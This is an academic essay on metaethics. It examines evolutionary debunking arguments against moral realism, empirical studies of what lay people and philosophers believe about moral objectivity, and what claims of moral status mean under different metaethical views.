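Gratitude, loyalty and resentment help people to cooperate, so natural selection may have favoured these feelings long before anyone could state a moral rule. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that realists cannot accommodate this history. The argument is directed at realism about all value, including what is good for a person as well as what is right or wrong.

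### Street's dilemma

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. According to realists, some truths about value hold independently of everything we value.
3. Either selection's influence was related to those truths or it was not.
4. If it was not, our judgements about value could be mostly true only by extraordinary luck.
5. If it was, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths.
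6. But there is a better scientific explanation of our values, and it does not mention such truths.
7. So realists must accept that most of our judgements about value are probably false, rely on luck, or defend a poor scientific hypothesis.

Street supports step 1 with judgements that people make almost everywhere, for example that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should return favours. Creatures who took a kindness as a reason to do harm would have left few descendants. In her view, selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than finished moral opinions. These tendencies influence the opinions that people later form. If we had evolved as lions did, males might often feel that they ought to kill another male's young, and females might not hold it against them.

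Street illustrates step 4 by comparing reliance on evolved values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the boat's course. The boat might arrive, but there is no reason to expect it to.

Derek Parfit suggested that natural selection may have given us the ability to respond to reasons, much as it gave giraffes long necks. Street replies that noticing a fire or a predator obviously helps an animal survive, but it is unclear how noticing an irreducible truth about duty would have helped anyone do so. She thinks judgements about value work more like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and more of their children survived. This account also explains judgements that many realists consider false, such as that outsiders deserve worse treatment.

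A realist could say that moral insight is a by-product of other abilities, like skill in astrophysics. Street answers that astrophysics extends a more basic ability to understand our surroundings, which selection favoured because it was accurate. Realists would need to posit a similar basic ability to grasp truths about value, and then explain where it came from.

Naturalists seem better placed, because if being good is the same as promoting cooperation, ancestors who could tell what promoted cooperation could tell what was good. But Street asks how we know that goodness is promoting cooperation rather than, say, promoting the welfare of every creature that can suffer. Naturalists answer such questions by consulting their considered moral judgements, which selection has also influenced.

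### Joyce's version

Richard Joyce, who proposed keeping morality as a useful fiction, published his own evolutionary argument in 2006. He imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that her belief came from the pill should suspend judgement, even though Napoleon did lose. Joyce thinks learning how our moral beliefs evolved should similarly lead us to suspend judgement about them.

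Newnham (2019) distinguishes Street's and Joyce's arguments by their targets: Street attacks realism, while Joyce attacks the justification of moral judgements in general. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, finds in both arguments the claim that if realism is true, our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified. Street thinks it would be absurd to give up all those beliefs, so she gives up realism. Joyce is willing to accept that they are unjustified. His conclusion is still weaker than error theory, because an unjustified belief can be true, as a belief caused by taking a pill could be.

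### When a belief is not evidence

A simple calculation shows what is right about both arguments. Let T mean that a claim is true, F that it is false, and B that people believe it. The probability that the claim is true, given that people believe it, is:

P(T | B) = P(B | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(B | T) × P(T) + P(B | F) × P(F)]

Suppose that, before considering what anyone believes, we think each of these claims is as likely to be true as false. The other figures are also invented.

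| Claim | Chance that people believe it if it is true | Chance that people believe it if it is false | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a leopard nearby | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Parents should care for their children | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

People are much more likely to believe that there is a leopard nearby when there is one, so their belief is good evidence that there is. If they were equally likely to come to believe that parents should care for their children whether or not it was true, their belief is evidence neither for nor against the claim, and leaves its probability unchanged.

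How sceptical we should be therefore depends on the starting figure. Street thinks there are a vast number of possible systems of value and that only our evolved judgements favour ours, which would make the starting figure tiny. A realist who finds it obvious that agony is bad might start close to 100 per cent. Street would object that selection would have made this seem obvious even if it were false.

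### Truths that could not have been otherwise

The second 90 per cent in the bottom row is supposed to be the chance that people would believe that parents should care for their children if this were false. That chance is hard to interpret because most realists think that basic moral truths are necessary. If they are right, and the moral supervenes on the natural, no possible world has the same natural facts as ours but gives parents no reason to care for their children. So we cannot ask what people in such a world would believe.

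The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, who compares morality with mathematics, bases an objection on this. He argues that learning where a belief came from can undermine it only by giving us reason to doubt that it is *sensitive* (we would not have held it if it had been false) or *safe* (we could not easily have been wrong). A necessary truth could not have been false, so on the usual view of such conditionals, a belief in it is automatically sensitive. We could easily have been wrong about such a truth only if we could easily have believed something else. So if people are right to value their children, and selection made it almost inevitable that they would, selection made their belief safer.

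Debunkers would therefore do better to argue that our values could easily have been different. Darwin thought that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, uses an example closer to humans. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6 per cent of their genes, but chimpanzees are far more violent. The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks this is because chimpanzees had to compete with gorillas for food, while bonobos evolved on the other side of the Congo River, where there were no gorillas. If such a small difference in circumstances had such large effects, our ancestors might easily have acquired other moral instincts. However, an ape's temperament is not a moral belief. A realist can also say that creatures with different needs would have had different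 duties, so their different beliefs might also have been true.

Debunkers can also question whether sensitivity and safety are all that matters. Suppose someone uses a calculator that always shows 9 to find the hundredth decimal digit of pi, which happens to be 9. The digit could not have been different, and the calculator could not easily have shown anything else, but someone who learned that it was stuck should stop relying on it. Clarke-Doane can answer that this person's method is unsafe, since the calculator would also show 9 for the ninety-ninth digit, which is 7. This seems right, but we know the calculator would be wrong there because we can work out the digits in another way. To decide whether our moral instincts are similarly unreliable on neighbouring questions, we would already need to know some of the answers.

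### Third factors

Street assumes that realists can connect selection with moral truth only by saying that selection favoured the ability to detect it. Several realists instead propose a third factor, which explains both why we hold a belief and why it is true.

- David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led creatures to value what helped them survive, so they tend to value things that are good.
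- Erik Wielenberg assumes that creatures with certain mental capacities have rights. A creature needs those capacities to believe that it has rights, so any creature with this belief is correct.
- Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, assumes that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for whoever feels it. Selection made us enjoy things such as nourishing food and our children's welfare, and we came to value what we enjoyed.

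None of these accounts requires selection to have favoured accuracy itself. If all the small marbles in a sieve are green, only green marbles will fall through, even though the sieve sorts by size. Similarly, selection could have left us with accurate judgements by favouring something that went with them. *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* argues that replies which rely on this distinction between what selection favours and what accompanies it are unacceptable in principle.

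Critics usually object that each account begins with a moral premise. If our moral judgement is in doubt, we cannot use it to show that it is sound. Koon compares realists who argue this way to an astrologer who is told that the planets cannot influence our lives and replies that she has seen in the stars that her horoscopes are reliable.

Skarsaune tries to avoid this by considering both possibilities. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, selection pushed us towards the truth. If not, many of our judgements about value are false, but they would be false whatever their history. A realist can accept both conditionals without claiming to know which possibility is true, which shows that realism and evolution are compatible. But a realist who wants to be confident that agony is bad still has to rely on the judgement that Street questions.

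These replies also defend only part of morality. The second cook, who does not see why the octopus's agony should count against boiling it, can accept Skarsaune's premise that pain is bad for the one who feels it and still deny that this gives him a reason to stop. Wielenberg's account explains why creatures that believe they have rights are correct, but an octopus presumably has no beliefs about rights, so the account would not cover it.

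Street has a separate argument about pain. Suppose a patient takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation from his broken leg. If that sensation still counts as pain, it is hard to believe that he has a reason to stop it. If it does not count as pain because he no longer dislikes it, then the badness of pain depends on an attitude. Skarsaune replies that realists such as Parfit never denied that pain involves disliking a sensation. They hold that its badness does not depend on anyone's *judgement* that it is bad. This seems a good reply, since a moral principle can be about attitudes without being true because of them.

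### What counts as a reason to expect error?

Vavova argues in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that debunkers conflate two principles. The first is that we should give up a belief unless we have good independent reason to think it true, while the second is that we should give up a belief if we have good reason to think it mistaken.

If debunkers use the stricter principle, their argument applies to far more than morality. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside everything we have learned from any of our senses, we have no independent reason to trust them. We would then also have to give up evolutionary biology, which depends on evidence from the senses. Vavova concludes that debunkers need the more lenient principle, and so have to show that our moral beliefs are probably *mistaken*.

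She thinks they cannot do this without making moral assumptions. For example, it may have been adaptive to distrust people who looked different, and we say that selection led us astray because we already believe that racism is wrong. If debunkers may rely on that belief, realists may rely on the belief that pain is bad. Without any moral assumptions, we cannot tell whether adaptive beliefs differ from true ones.

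Koon replies that we can learn that we are bad judges of a subject without knowing anything about it. A child who hears the phrase "morphic resonance fields" on television can ask her father whether she could sense one, and believe him when he says no. This case is not quite parallel, because the child reasonably thinks her father knows about the subject, whereas debunkers say that nobody has moral knowledge on realist terms. Koon's other example is better: if we discovered that aliens had chosen our moral instincts by some chance process, most of us would lose confidence in them without first needing a list of moral truths.

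But suspending judgement about morality includes suspending judgement about whether the aliens chose well. To conclude that they *probably* chose badly, Koon has to treat our moral outlook as one of many possibilities, none of which deserves much more weight than the others. That again gives our outlook a tiny starting figure, which evolutionary biology does not supply. *Three Problems for the Evolutionary Debunking Argument* likewise argues that debunkers must assume or establish their conclusion in advance.

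Vavova's argument still leaves realists with some difficulty. We can check our senses against one another, and we often learn from experience when they are wrong. Moral intuitions have no comparable check from outside morality. Realists could point out that moral demands seem objective to us, but Levy and Weinshtock Saadon, in *Evolutionary debunking of (arguments for) moral realism*, argue that this impression loses its force as evidence if selection explains it.

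Vavova also argues that the most ambitious version of Street's argument undermines itself. Selection presumably influenced our sense of what counts as good evidence too, and debunkers rely on that sense when they tell us to revise our beliefs. Koon answers with the case of Eric, who learns that he has taken a drug that distorts his judgement about all norms, including those of evidence. Eric cannot fully trust his reasoning about how to respond, but this hardly entitles him to keep the moral opinions he formed under the drug's influence. Koon's reply is persuasive, though Eric has ordinary evidence about the drug from its label, while a debunker has to use the suspect norms to establish the evolutionary story itself.

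### Can reflection correct our instincts?

William Fitzpatrick argues that natural selection may have given us the raw materials for moral thinking, but that reflection can take us far beyond them. People who condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls can give reasons, such as that it is cruel and deprives the girls of important goods, and he thinks they hold their belief because they grasp those reasons. Russ Shafer-Landau adds that some moral beliefs, such as the belief that all people have equal worth, brought no obvious reproductive advantage, so selection may not have influenced them. Michael Huemer makes a similar argument from moral progress.

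Similarly, physicists have corrected many of people's natural expectations about moving objects. Scarfone (2024) uses a distinction from the natural sciences to develop this kind of reply in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*.

McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, answers that we cannot begin to reflect on whether a practice is wrong without some idea of what makes practices wrong, and he thinks that idea came from evolution. A scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data cannot correct it just by thinking carefully. The scientist might rely on what he knows from other experiments, but McKay thinks that in the moral case we have no other source of knowledge to rely on.

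McKay doubts that culture could provide a better starting point. Cultural selection can spread ideas for reasons unrelated to their truth. For example, people who think contraception is immoral tend to have more children to whom they can pass on the belief. He thinks that escaping both natural and cultural selection would also count against a moral belief, because selection is the only known process that reliably produces accurate ways of thinking.

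McKay's comparison with bad data is less decisive than it looks. If some of our moral intuitions are accurate, we might use them to correct others, just as a detective can learn a lot from several unreliable witnesses because they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. But this works best when the witnesses have not talked to one another, and humans inherited their instincts from the same ancestors. By reflecting, we can probably remove mistakes that conflict with our other values, such as an inherited suspicion of outsiders, but we are much less likely to notice a mistake that affects all of those values.

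McKay thinks mathematics and science are safer than morality because ancestors with false beliefs about quantities and causes would have died sooner. Clarke-Doane questions this for mathematics. If one lion goes behind a bush and then another does, it helps to expect two lions, but that is a fact about lions, and expecting two would have been just as useful to our ancestors if numbers did not exist. If he is right, realists about morality are in the same position as realists about numbers, which many people would find reassuring.

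### How much does evolution explain?

Street calls her evolutionary claims "speculations" and makes her argument conditional on their being roughly true. Koon sees an emerging consensus that moral thinking is largely an adaptation for cooperation. Others give selection a smaller role. Marcus Arvan argues that moral thinking combines abilities, such as planning ahead and taking other people's perspectives, that evolved for other purposes, and that people learn moral norms from their culture.

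Skarsaune doubts that inherited tendencies influence us much when they do not involve pleasure or pain. Christian ethics rejects returning harm for harm, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and many people reject favouring their own group. Selection also explains many moral disagreements poorly. Brandt's Hopi informants and white Americans had the same distant ancestors but disagreed about whether it was acceptable for children to play roughly with captive birds.

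Louise Hanson raised a different doubt in 2017, arguing that debunkers confuse explaining the makeup of a population with explaining the attitudes of its members. Selection may explain why a population consists mostly of people who value their children, much as a strict admissions test explains why a class consists of good readers. But the test does not explain why any particular pupil can read, and selection may not explain why a particular woman values her child. Street accepts that selection explains patterns in populations but not the attitudes of individuals. She can reply that a woman's genes and upbringing explain her attitude, and that this explanation need not involve moral truth either.

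This reply fits Street's view that her dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian". She thinks *any* good scientific explanation of our values that leaves out moral truths would cause realists the same trouble. Doubts about evolutionary psychology therefore weaken step 1 but leave the underlying worry, which is much the same as Harman's about the burning cat. The Humanist's recent *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* summarises a dissertation that likewise presents evolutionary debunking as part of a broader explanatory challenge to realism, and discusses how people should deliberate if that challenge succeeds. Guzmán (2026) examines Street's dilemma in a dissertation on truth-tracking and whether a belief's history can defeat it.

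### Do the other positions escape?

Street thinks anti-realists can easily explain why our evolved values match the truth. Her Humean constructivism makes our reasons depend on our own values, so the match is no more surprising than the match between a diamond's price and what people will pay for it. But on her view, if we had evolved as lions did, we might have had reason to kill another male's young.

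Relativists can give a similar explanation, and error theorists do not have to explain moral knowledge because they think there is none. If Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard can derive moral requirements from agency itself, those requirements do not depend on which desires natural selection gave us.

Berker thinks Street's arguments threaten Humean constructivism as much as realism. The claim that all our reasons depend on our attitudes is a claim about what gives us reasons, and Street presumably relied on her own judgement to reach it. If she may rely on evolved judgement for this, realists may too. Berker adds that part of her challenge is the old problem of how to justify our most basic ways of thinking without using them, and that rejecting realism does not solve it. Koon replies that we know very little about the psychological origins of constructivist theories, whereas there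 is good evidence that selection influenced our moral instincts. This answers the charge that biology threatens both views equally, but it does not solve the old problem.

Quasi-realists say that boiling octopuses alive would be wrong even if we had evolved to approve of it. Street set their view aside in 2006, but argued in 2011 that this kind of mind-independence leaves them with the same difficulty as realists. If creatures with other attitudes would have been mistaken, quasi-realists need to explain why selection happened to give us the right ones. They could say that the right attitudes are those that follow from our own, but their view would then be similar to Street's.

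A quasi-realist can answer from within her own moral outlook. She thinks suffering matters, and selection gave humans some sympathy with those who suffer, so she can conclude that selection made us better moral judges than creatures without sympathy. But this is a third-factor reply, and Street objects to it for the same reason as before. If a quasi-realist may assume that suffering matters, so may Enoch. Quasi-realists can still explain moral thought without mentioning moral facts, but that explanation does not show why our thoughts about suffering should be correct.

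### Debunking only part of morality

Some utilitarians try to use evolution to discredit particular moral beliefs. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save five. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene suggests that our ancestors evolved a strong aversion to violence at close quarters but had no opportunity to evolve one to killing by pulling a lever. Peter Singer argued in 2005 that it cannot matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. He concluded that we should distrust our reluctance to push and accept the reasoning that one death is better than five.

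Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer later extended the argument to partiality. Caring more about ourselves, our relatives and members of our own species helped our ancestors' genes to spread. Caring equally about everyone would probably have been a disadvantage. They infer that reason, rather than natural selection, explains why careful thinkers accept that each individual's good matters equally.

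Vavova objects that such arguments depend little on biology. When employers prefer an applicant with a stereotypically white name to one with an identical CV and a stereotypically black name, we distrust their judgement because we think names are irrelevant. We do not need to know how the preference evolved. Similarly, Singer's argument about the trolley depends on the moral premise that the way of killing is irrelevant, and someone who already accepts this does not need the evolutionary explanation.

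Guy Kahane raises the opposite problem, that the evolutionary story may undermine too much. If selection gave us concern for a few people, and we reached impartial concern by extending it, then impartial concern may be suspect too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that reason corrected our partiality instead of extending it. But the principle that everyone's good matters equally leaves open what anyone's good consists in. Utilitarians have to add a claim like "pain is bad", and selection could explain that belief too, because it is among the most useful an animal could have.

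Utilitarians could say that we know directly, by feeling pain, that it is bad. A mother might reply that she knows just as directly that she has special reasons to care for her own child. Utilitarians may have good moral arguments for trusting only the first judgement, but natural selection encouraged both.

The same difficulty affects the attempt to debunk indifference to animals. Since octopuses cannot reciprocate, selection is unlikely to have given our ancestors much sympathy for them. The second cook would probably feel nothing for the octopus whether or not its agony mattered, so his lack of feeling is no evidence either way. To persuade him, someone could point out that he thinks his own pain matters and ask what makes the octopus's pain different. That is a reasonable question, but it relies on his belief that his own pain matters, which selection would have given him whether or not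 it was true.

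## What lay people and philosophers believe about morality

Someone who watches the second cook boil a live octopus may feel that it is wrong whatever anyone thinks about it. Many realists believe that ordinary people experience morality in this way, and that we should therefore presume realism is true unless there is good reason to reject it. Philosophers call this the presumptive argument.

1. Moral requirements seem to people to hold independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them.
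2. We should presume that things are as they seem until we have good reason to think otherwise.
3. So we should presume that realism is true until someone gives us good reason to reject it.

Pölzler and Wright (2019) observe in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* that even opponents such as Mackie and Blackburn have accepted that realism starts with this advantage. As a result, realists have often tried only to answer objections, not to give positive arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that realism can plausibly claim common sense on its side, but adds that other arguments might easily outweigh this. Step 1 is a claim about psychology, and for a long time philosophers relied on their own impressions to support it.

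### Answers that vary with the issue

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. They included the claims that Boston is further north than Los Angeles and that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and said whether it was true, false or an opinion. The experimenter then picked statements on which each student had a firm view and told the student that somebody else disagreed.

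A student who called a statement true and thought a person who disagreed was surely mistaken scored 3 for objectivity. A student who called it an opinion and thought neither of them had to be mistaken scored 1. The average score was 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. In a second experiment, 76 people said whether each statement could have a correct answer, instead of calling it true, false or an opinion. Ethical statements then scored 2.60, about the same as facts.

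These averages seem to support step 1, but they conceal large differences between moral issues.

| Statement | Average agreement (1 to 6), first experiment | Called it true, first experiment | Said there could be a correct answer, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 5.77 | 61% | 83% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 5.86 | 54% | 79% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 5.42 | 36% | 51% |
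| Assisted death is permissible | 4.36 | 8% | 17% |
| Abortion is permissible | 4.12 | 2% | 22% |

Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment and 9 of the 76 people in the second gave the same kind of answer about all eight ethical statements they rated. Strength of agreement does not fully explain the variation, since the students agreed almost as strongly about charity as about robbery. Beebe reports in *How Different Kinds of Disagreement Impact Folk Metaethical Judgments* that Goodwin and Darley later found that people generally treat condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise for good deeds. Age may also matter, since younger participants in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) attributed less objectivity to ethical statements than older ones did.

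In a 2011 study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, participants considered a moral case on which a fellow student and another person disagreed, and said whether at least one of them must be wrong. They were less inclined to say so if the other person came from an isolated warrior society than if he was another student, and even less inclined if he was an extraterrestrial with a very different psychology. In *Aspects of Folk Morality*, Sarkissian concludes that people's views about the nature of morality are "woolier" than most philosophers have assumed.

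A realist could say that participants doubted whether an extraterrestrial means what we mean by "wrong", as with Moral Twin Earth, but this is less plausible for the human warrior. The experiment also raises a problem for Goodwin and Darley's scoring. A Princeton student who says that another American is surely mistaken about robbery could be a cultural relativist, since relativists allow that people who share standards can make mistakes.

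### Universal, widely shared or stance-independent

People who call a moral claim "objective" could mean at least three things. They may mean that it is universal, so that "boiling octopuses alive is wrong" applies to everyone. They may mean that nearly everyone accepts it. Or they may mean that it is stance-independent, which is the only one of these meanings that makes someone a realist.

A moral claim can be universal, stance-independent or widely accepted without being all three. A campaigner who is the first person in her country to object to boiling octopuses might consider her claim universal and stance-independent while knowing that hardly anyone accepts it. Korsgaard's moral requirements are universal but not stance-independent. If different castes had different duties built into the universe, those duties would be stance-independent without being universal.

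Asking whether a claim is true does not solve the problem. In Goodwin and Darley's first experiment, 86% of students called a statement about driving on the left true, more than said so about robbery, even though the side of the road people should drive on is a convention. Moss et al. (2025), in *Signaling intolerance*, add that researchers have used terms such as "realism", "objectivism" and "absolutism" inconsistently, sometimes using different words for the same position. Their title suggests that people's answers may also be partly social signals. Someone who says that both sides could be right about abortion may be showing that she tolerates disagreement, rather than describing what makes moral claims true.

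Answers may also remain hard to interpret even if the questions are better worded. A participant who says that tormenting octopuses would be wrong even if everyone approved sounds like a realist, but, as Blackburn would point out, she may only be expressing a firm moral opinion.

### Mostly anti-realist answers

Pölzler and Wright designed a survey to avoid as many of these confusions as possible. They first explained the difference between moral claims and claims about the nature of morality, and tested whether participants understood it. They then asked about moral objectivity in several ways. In one task, participants chose whether moral facts were most like discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions, individual inventions or illusions.

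In another task, Pölzler and Wright asked participants about two people from the same culture who disagreed on a moral question. Participants who said only one of them was right then considered the same disagreement between people from different cultures. Those who still said only one was right considered a case in which God had given the two people different commands. The task let Pölzler and Wright separate realists from cultural relativists and from people who think morality depends on God.

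One survey covered 172 Americans, some students and others online workers. The results are based on the 117 who met its standards for attention and effort. On average, 77% of their answers about morality in general were anti-realist, as were 89% of their answers about particular issues such as the death penalty. Half the participants consistently gave anti-realist answers, and none consistently gave realist ones. Many thought moral truth depended partly on their own beliefs and partly on those of their culture.

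A stricter definition would make the realist share even smaller. Pölzler and Wright count people who think moral facts depend on God's will as realists, because such facts would not depend on any human mind. But if an act is wrong only because God forbids it, its wrongness still depends on God's stance, a possibility Socrates raises with Euthyphro. Without these answers, the realist share falls to 13% for morality in general and 8% for particular issues.

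To see why earlier studies had found more realism, Pölzler and Wright rescored their own data using the older method, which counts people as realists if they think only one of two disagreeing people from the same culture is right. The realist share of answers about particular issues rose from 11% to 40%. This is good evidence that the older method exaggerated how many people are realists.

The new method may instead exaggerate how anti-realist people are. Most tasks offered four anti-realist answers and two realist ones, so careless participants would tend to look like anti-realists. Pölzler and Wright reply that their disagreement task produced mostly realist answers when they used it for scientific statements in a separate study. But none of their ten moral statements concerned murder or rape, about which people might be more realist, and the lesson at the start could have changed what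 participants thought.

*Moral progress, knowledge and error* tested other signs of realism and found a similar result. Its participants did not generally believe in objective moral progress, knowledge or error, and considered these little or no more objective than matters of convention or personal preference. The same was true of a sample of philosophers and philosophy students.

### What people say and what they presuppose

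Realists can reply that surveys measure the wrong thing. David Brink wrote in 1989 that his appeal to common sense was "not a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll". He meant that moral thought and practice presuppose objective facts, whatever people say when asked.

One of Pölzler and Wright's results shows why this reply is attractive. When participants considered two people who disagreed about whether a man may cheat on his wife merely because he is bored with the marriage, none gave a realist answer, and about a third said that both people were right. Few of them would probably accept that answer from a husband who had just cheated on them. We also think we can discover that our disapproval of someone was misguided, which seems to require something for the disapproval to be wrong about.

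Enoch proposed three thought experiments to convince people that they are implicitly committed to moral objectivity even if they deny it. *Are People Implicitly Moral Objectivists?* turns all three into survey experiments. Pölzler and Wright say the first attempts to measure implicit views suggest that most people may be anti-realists implicitly as well as explicitly. Too little of this research has been done so far to settle the question.

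Brink's reply also changes the argument. Quasi-realists say they can explain why people criticise a cheating husband, refuse to compromise and worry that they might be mistaken. To show that these practices presuppose realism, realists have to show that the quasi-realist explanations fail. They may be able to do so, but they would then have to argue for realism's advantage rather than assume it.

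### The donation experiment

Believing in moral realism might affect how people behave. Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, tested this near subway stations in Boston, where Durwin asked 138 passers-by to donate to a charity for impoverished children. He first asked one group whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong wherever a person comes from. He asked another whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that "there are no absolute right answers to any moral questions". A control group heard neither question.

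People who heard the first question were twice as likely to donate as those in either of the other groups. Durwin's own expectations could have influenced the result, but Young and Durwin report that canvassers who did not know the hypothesis found the same basic pattern. In an online version, 191 participants said how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The average was $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after the anti-realist one and $6.17 after a question about online studies. However, the realist question did not increase the share of people who said they would give anything at all, which was about 80%, compared with 90% in each of the other groups. That difference could easily be due to chance.

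*Should Environmental Ethicists Fear Moral Anti-Realism?* (Schwenkenbecher and Rubin, 2019) objects that the street questions contrasted universalism with relativism. Constructivists and expressivists can agree that some things are wrong wherever you come from, so the first question did not specifically encourage realism. All but one of the passers-by agreed with whichever question they heard, which suggests that many would have agreed with both. The experiment gives some evidence that a reminder of universal moral standards makes people more generous, but it does not show that belief in stance-independent facts does. Even if it did show this, it would not follow that the belief is true.

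### What philosophers believe

Philosophers are more sympathetic to realism. In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed 1,785 philosophers, about 23% of those it invited. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of those who answered the question on moral realism accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. In a separate question, 1,024 respondents chose among particular positions and could select more than one.

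| Position | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

The 62% may include some philosophers who are not realists in the stronger sense, because the first question did not define realism and some constructivists call themselves realists. The choices in the second question did not include relativism, which was popular with Pölzler and Wright's participants.

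Philosophers know the arguments better than most people, and are less likely to infer that there are no moral facts merely because people disagree. Their opinion is therefore some evidence that popular reasons for relativism are weak. But they have no experiments that could correct a shared mistake, and people who already believe in moral truth may be more likely to become moral philosophers. The majority who favour realism also disagree about what moral facts are. Fewer than a third of respondents favoured any one of the five positions, so most did not favour the correct one.

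### Why morality might feel objective

Levy and Weinshtock Saadon argue that even if the surveys are misleading and morality does feel objective to most people, natural selection could explain this feeling away. They draw on a proposal by the philosopher Kyle Stanford. For example, a hunter who saw sharing meat as a personal taste would have no reason to mind if others did not share, so they could easily exploit her. If she felt that *everyone* had to share, she would share her own meat and avoid partners who kept theirs. Feeling that moral demands come from outside us may therefore have protected cooperative people, whether or not any demands really do.

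Street's dilemma is meant to show that realists cannot trust their moral judgements. Levy and Weinshtock Saadon need only the weaker conclusion that the sense of morality as objective is no evidence for realism. Someone could accept this and remain sure that cruelty is wrong. Skarsaune answers Street by assuming that pain is bad, but the same assumption would not help a realist here, because constructivists and expressivists can accept it. The realist would have to assume that the badness of pain is stance-independent, which is the point in dispute.

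Naturalist realists have a better reply, which they also give to Harman. They say that if moral requirements just are requirements of cooperation, Stanford's explanation already includes the moral facts. Levy and Weinshtock Saadon accept that such an account might be as simple as their own, but say that no naturalist has yet worked it out in detail.

Other realists can question the evolutionary story, since Stanford's proposal has several rivals and some psychologists doubt that people everywhere experience morality as objective. But a realist who presses the psychologists' doubt weakens step 1 of the presumptive argument. Realists seem safer giving up the presumption and relying on other arguments, such as Enoch's argument from deliberation. Levy and Weinshtock Saadon leave room for this, because they conclude only that neither realism nor its denial is the default position.

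## What a claim of moral status means on each view

The claim that an octopus matters for its own sake contains three smaller claims, and the metaethical dispute concerns only two of them. DeGrazia and Millum, in *Moral Status*, divide such claims roughly like this:

1. The octopus has interests, so things can go well or badly for it.
2. Moral agents have obligations about how they treat it.
3. They have those obligations because of the octopus's interests.

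A vandal who slashes a painting may also break an obligation, but only to people, because a painting has no interests. Kant could accept the first two claims about the octopus but not the third, since he based his opposition to animal cruelty on duties to human beings.

Scientists can investigate the first claim without doing any metaethics. For example, fish show signs of pain when researchers put a noxious chemical on their lips, and fewer signs after a dose of morphine. The metaethical views differ over the second and third claims.

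| View | What the second and third claims amount to | What would make them mistaken | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | The octopus's interests give us reasons, and this is a fact that the sciences do not study | Its interests give us no such reasons, whatever anyone thinks | Reflect on cases, principles and moral concepts |
| Naturalist realism | The octopus's interests help determine which acts have the natural property that is wrongness | That property has nothing to do with octopuses' interests | Investigate which property wrongness is, then study octopuses |
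| Constructivism | A requirement to consider its interests follows from the standpoint of agents | No such requirement follows | Work out what that standpoint commits agents to |
| Expressivism | The speaker opposes ignoring its interests, and opposes this because of those interests | The octopus does not matter, which is itself a moral judgement | Learn about octopuses and test one's attitudes against one another |
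| Relativism | Some moral framework requires people to consider its interests | That framework does not require this | Study the framework and the facts it treats as relevant |
| Error theory | They try to state a moral fact | There are no moral facts | Philosophical argument, since studying octopuses would not help |

Suppose that people study octopuses and reflect on them for two hundred years, and end up certain that octopuses do not matter. A non-naturalist can say that everyone is wrong, though it is hard to see how anyone would discover this after the best available method had failed. A naturalist who identifies wrongness with harm to sentient creatures can say that boiling octopuses still harms sentient creatures and is therefore still wrong. A constructivist who defines moral truth as the outcome of ideal reflection can say that people are wrong only if their reflection was not ideal.

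If people stopped believing that boiling octopuses is wrong, a quasi-realist who opposes the practice would judge them by her current attitudes and say they had become callous. A relativist would say that octopuses do not matter relative to the new framework but may matter relative to ours. An error theorist would say that people had given up a false belief, but would acquire another if they concluded that boiling octopuses was morally permissible.

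Most of these philosophers would conduct an ordinary argument in much the same way. They would ask the second cook, who boils the octopus although he knows it is in agony, why he would not do the same to a dog. If he had no answer, the realist would take this as a sign that he had missed a fact, and the expressivist as a sign that his attitudes did not fit together.

### Why metaethics does not choose the grounds

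*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* separates the question of what it means to say that something has moral status from which property gives it that status. On the second question, *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) lists several proposed requirements for full moral status, including the ability to will, self-awareness, the capacity to care, and the capacity to take part in communal relationships. None of these proposals requires a particular metaethical view.

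A non-naturalist could agree with Kant that only rational beings matter for their own sake, and add that this is true whatever anyone thinks. On her view, the second cook does not wrong the octopus. An expressivist could oppose causing suffering to any sentient creature, and would then think that the cook does wrong it. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin quote a similar point from John O'Neill and colleagues, who say that rejecting realism does not rule out intrinsic value in non-humans, and that accepting realism does not establish it.

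The same is true of arguments about the grounds of moral status. DeGrazia and Millum use "person" to mean a being that understands itself as having a life story, and they argue that a being can have moral status without being a person.

1. Suppose that someone beats a wild bird to death for no good reason. Nobody owns the bird and nobody will ever find out.
2. This is wrong.
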